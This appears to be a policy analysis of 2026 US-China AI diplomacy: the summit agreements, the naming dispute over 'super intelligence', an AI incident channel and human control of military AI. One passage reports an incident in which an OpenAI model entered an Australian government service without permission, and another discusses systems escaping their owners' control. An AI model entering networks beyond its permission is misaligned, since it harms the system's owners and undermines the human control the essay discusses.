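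Bessent also thought the US was in a position to talk because it was ahead. In May he said he did not expect there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, but gave no details of what it would cover. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the trip, alongside those on trade and investment. Before the summit Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests that his concerns went beyond the use of AI by criminals.

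Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that they would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. A few days before they began, Bessent said the US was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

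Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the world's two leading AI powers needed to become less opaque to each other.

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day didn't fully support that claim. He called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

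Late the next day, the White House nevertheless announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump's agreement is consistent with his reluctance because neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. He could leave American AI development unchanged and still promise to warn Beijing if an American system escaped human control.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its account on the night of Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages of both. The last row of the table also uses the Chinese summary of the leaders' conversation.

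| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
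| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue | "AI must be kept under human control" |

The two governments agree on nearly everything practical, and their clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders would call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government's account, published a day later, does not use the new term. *Urgent* (2026), the first notice of the agreement from the state news agency Xinhua, also refers only to AI. Either Xi agreed to the term only for American use, or the White House mistook politeness for agreement.

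The name would matter most in an alert. Suppose an American drone with ordinary image-recognition software strays into a Chinese naval exercise. The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI of any kind, so it would call this an SI incident. A Chinese duty officer who received a message about a "super intelligence incident" could reasonably think that something far more dangerous than a drone had escaped. The two governments could avoid this by describing the machine and what it did, without using either label.

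The White House said "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November". Under the White House's wording, an exchange in October could count as the next one. This small difference affects whether anyone has missed a deadline.

The White House passage contains no equivalent of Xi's line on human control, which fits the two sides' positions on 24 September. Before Shenzhen, only Beijing had put the broader principle in writing. On 28 September, the Chinese government called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China may therefore want the talks to help it develop AI as well as make AI safer.

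### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent described the American agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and he wanted them to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about the differences. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human authority as subjects.

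Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Over the next two days, three people each gave a different account of what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

| Who and when | What he said about AI | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC, 19 November | Both countries want at least "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned in the reported remarks |
| Xi, in the Chinese summary, 19 November | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control | Not mentioned |
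| Bessent, to CNBC, 20 November | People should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | The main point |

Trump admitted that he and Xi had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and repeated that he opposed strong regulation. Agreeing to guardrails was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave things as they were, but they can't restrict anything until they are defined.

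Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the sentence on human control as something Xi urged on both countries, not as something they had agreed on. The same account reports an agreement on an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The official who wrote the summary evidently distinguished agreements from proposals, and recorded no agreement on military AI.

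As of 5 December 2026, China does not appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's military point, and no text of it appears to have been published. There also appear to be no reports that the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that the governments had announced no separate date for it. They may have met without announcing it, or they may regard the leaders' hour in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. Late in the month, Udinmwen (2026) still noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

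An omission from China's account is weak evidence by itself. In 2024, China's main summary of the Lima meeting was incomplete, and a Chinese spokesperson supplied the missing part a day later. This time, more than two weeks passed without a similar statement. Both governments also described the limited nuclear pledge in nearly the same words, while the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is what one American official said on television.

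Trump and Xi issued one joint declaration in Shenzhen, together with Vladimir Putin. They affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also covers UN reform and fuel supplies. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) adds the immunity of leaders from international courts. Neither account lists AI among the declaration's subjects. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia had opposed similar wording before, and Xi may not have wanted to raise it in front of Putin.

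### What counts as a major military action

In a single interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that would restrict very different things. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The table applies each wording to four hypothetical cases.

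| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Start of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile defence system fires by itself at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders an invasion, and drones then pick their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An AI agent answers a cyberattack by shutting down a power grid | Forbidden | Forbidden if this is "major" | Forbidden if this is an "operation" |
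| Software proposes a building, and an officer approves the strike in ten seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither country is likely to accept the broadest wording, because it would forbid automatic defences against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. So Bessent probably meant a narrower one. If he meant that a person must approve only the start of a major operation, the agreement changes very little, because a commander could order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

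The grid case matters most. An agent may act within seconds and do as much damage as a bombing raid, yet nobody has agreed whether such an action counts as military, major or an operation. A definition based on consequences would help. The two governments could, for instance, treat an action as major if it may kill people on the other side, damage its nuclear forces or their command network, or cut off power or water to civilians. That list is short enough to negotiate and would cover most of the ways a malfunction might start a war.

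The United States and China would still have to decide what "involved" means. An officer who approves a strike in ten seconds is involved, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, makes that a weak check. It would be hard to persuade armed forces to accept a stricter rule when each wants to act faster than the other.

### When to send an alert, and who sends it

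The incident channel has similar gaps. Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident with its models. Nobody has said publicly what makes an incident serious, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that the triggers were unclear. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

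OpenAI's Medicare incident is a useful test of rules for when the US and China must alert each other to AI incidents. An American company's model entered an Australian government service without permission. It apparently took nobody's personal records, and China was not affected. A rule that covers only harm to the other country would not require the US to alert China, but a rule that covers any model outside its maker's control probably would, because a model that has entered an Australian network might enter a Chinese one next.

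Reporting everything would make Beijing less likely to notice the events that affect it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems in the US do something unexpected outside their test environments 1,000 times a year, and that ten of these events touch Chinese networks or forces. If Washington reported all 1,000, Beijing would get almost three alerts a day, and its duty officers would soon stop reading them closely. Alerts for only the ten would arrive less than once a month, and somebody would read them.

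Given the channel's purpose, a government should send an alert when the other government might reasonably mistake the event for an attack, or when a system is loose and its owner can't stop it. By that test, the Australian case would not have required an alert once OpenAI knew the model was back under control.

How quickly a warning arrives depends on who staffs the line. The company usually learns of the problem first. It would have to tell an American agency, which would tell a Chinese office, which would then have to reach the PLA unit whose screens had gone dark. If each handover took an hour, the Chinese commander would wait three hours for an explanation and might decide to retaliate long before it came. The people on the line therefore need the authority to wake a general and enough technical knowledge to judge what a company tells them.

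Both governments also have to act on a warning. The sender could promise to shut down the system and report again within a fixed time, and the receiver could promise to check its own records before it retaliates. Neither promise would need a treaty, but each government would have to decide beforehand who can make one at any hour.

### Why the Treasury leads

It is odd for a treasury secretary to announce rules for war; national security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks. Even then, the Americans treated the talks as a matter of national security, while the Chinese treated them more as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

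In 2026 the two sides used their trade talks to discuss AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and plans to handle the follow-up through the same mechanism. The meeting was the eighth round of those consultations, so Bessent and He already had a working relationship and a reason to keep meeting. The Treasury was also helping banks with flaws that AI had found, so it knew something about the danger that started the talks.

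An AI dialogue tied to trade talks may survive a crisis that would end one run through military channels. Beijing has broken off military contacts in anger more than once, most recently after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but both countries would lose a great deal of money if they broke off trade talks.

But Bessent cannot carry out most of what he has announced. Hegseth decides how American forces use AI, and the Commerce Department decides which chips China may buy. When reporters asked Bessent about chip sale approvals in May, he said they were not a Treasury matter. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng handles the economy, and the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission under Xi. Bessent and He can agree that people should be involved in military decisions, but neither has the authority to tell officers what that requires.

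Discussing AI in trade talks also invites bargaining. Chinese delegates wanted to discuss chips in Geneva in 2024, and because trade officials already exchange tariff cuts for soybean purchases, China could easily ask for a chip licence in return for an incident report. Bessent could guard against this by moving the incident channel to officials with no power over trade and keeping only the general dialogue for himself and He Lifeng.

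### Whether the US can race and talk at once

Bessent holds that the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition", but he also wants American labs to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The week of the summit tested whether these positions can coexist. On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still welcomed Trump warmly on Thursday. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip limits as a new source of friction in an otherwise upbeat meeting.

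So the new limits did not stop the leaders from talking, which is some evidence for Bessent, but not strong evidence, because Xi had many other reasons to host a successful summit. Friction over chips would more likely show up later, such as when nobody schedules a working meeting or Beijing doesn't confirm a statement. Both seem to have happened, but no evidence connects either to chips.

Chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead, while the channel is meant to make accidents less likely to turn into wars. But controls can also raise enmity. In the 2013 race model, if tighter controls widened the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raised China's enmity from 0.8 to 1, the risk of disaster would stay at 50%.

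Bessent's claim that a lead protects against cyberattacks makes sense, within limits. If an American model can find a flaw six months before a Chinese model can, American companies have six months to repair it. A bank that needs eight months will still be exposed. A longer lead would help such a bank, but so would faster repairs, and helping companies with repairs does not provoke China.

Other parts of the American agenda are harder to separate from competition. A country that explains how it tests models before release may reveal what they can do. The hardest part to separate is a rule that people must be involved, because it becomes a greater disadvantage as combat speeds up. If 100 drones arrive within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one, 17 officers would have to work at once. An army that expects its rival to leave the judging to software will be tempted to do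 the same. The agreement can remain separate from competition only while it is limited to decisions that neither army wants to speed up, such as whether to begin a war.

Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China led raises another problem. If both governments insisted on negotiating from ahead, they could negotiate only if each believed it led. A government that wanted talks would also have another reason to race. China has not followed this rule, since its officials came to New York while it was well behind in chips and somewhat behind in models. The remark may better describe what makes talks acceptable to Trump's supporters than what makes them useful.

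Cai, the scholar at Fudan, supports exchanging incident reports, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes. But she wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the US had defined alone. If Bessent asks China to adopt rules the US has already written, he may lose even the practical exchanges that both sides want.

### Rival advice on what to discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander favour a narrow technical exchange. They want the two governments to decide first who should attend, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva. They also want the governments to settle how the talks should treat open-source models and Chinese access to American models. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested a similar start, in which the two sides would share limited, non-sensitive technical information, but he warned that distrust could hinder this.

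Chinese specialists have given much the same advice. Xiao considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic". Before the May summit she proposed exchanges on how to evaluate models, a common vocabulary, scenario exercises and a line for reporting incidents. Now that the two sides have agreed on the channel, it most needs the vocabulary and exercises. Officials from each side could mark which incidents on an invented list they would report, then debate the differences. This would cost almost nothing and would show within a day or two how much they disagree about what to report.

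However, a technical exchange cannot settle what Bessent announced in Shenzhen. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS would put military AI first, because accidents between armed forces are the kind most likely to start a war. Their proposal can build on the nuclear pledge, which both governments have at least published. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants more nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join that pledge, and wants China and the US to work out in detail how to assess and control the risks.

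This advice addresses the gravest danger but is harder to follow. Hegseth has shown no public interest in such talks, the PLA is secretive, and a dispute over Taiwan could quickly end them. Starting in the Treasury's dialogue avoids all three problems for a while, but it leaves out the people who would have to follow any agreement.

Most opponents of talks, like the National Institute for Public Policy, think that Beijing uses diplomacy to slow the US. The September and November agreements are a poor example of this, since they slow nobody down. Sceptics could make a better argument from Shenzhen, that an agreement only one side has described could be worse than none. If Americans come to believe that the PLA has accepted a rule Beijing never confirmed, they may take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

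Another worry is what Beijing might ask for in return for an agreement on AI. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump not to let arms sales to Taiwan become leverage in any negotiation with China. The more a president values an AI agreement, the more he may be tempted to make concessions on other issues. Xinhua reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the US does not support Taiwan's independence. American presidents have said this for decades, however, and nothing links his statement to AI.

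These objections are reasons to put the agreement in writing, with equivalent wording in both languages, and to keep it separate from other bargains. The incident channel is still worth pursuing despite them, because it requires no concession and would be useful even if the two governments completely distrusted each other. The technical and military proposals can also be combined. Technical officials could draft the definitions now, and one or two officers from each side could say whether a commander could use them.

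Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The action plan they agreed to draw up would be a convenient place for a sentence on military AI. If both China and the United States publish that sentence, the Shenzhen agreement will be about as well documented as the Lima agreement.
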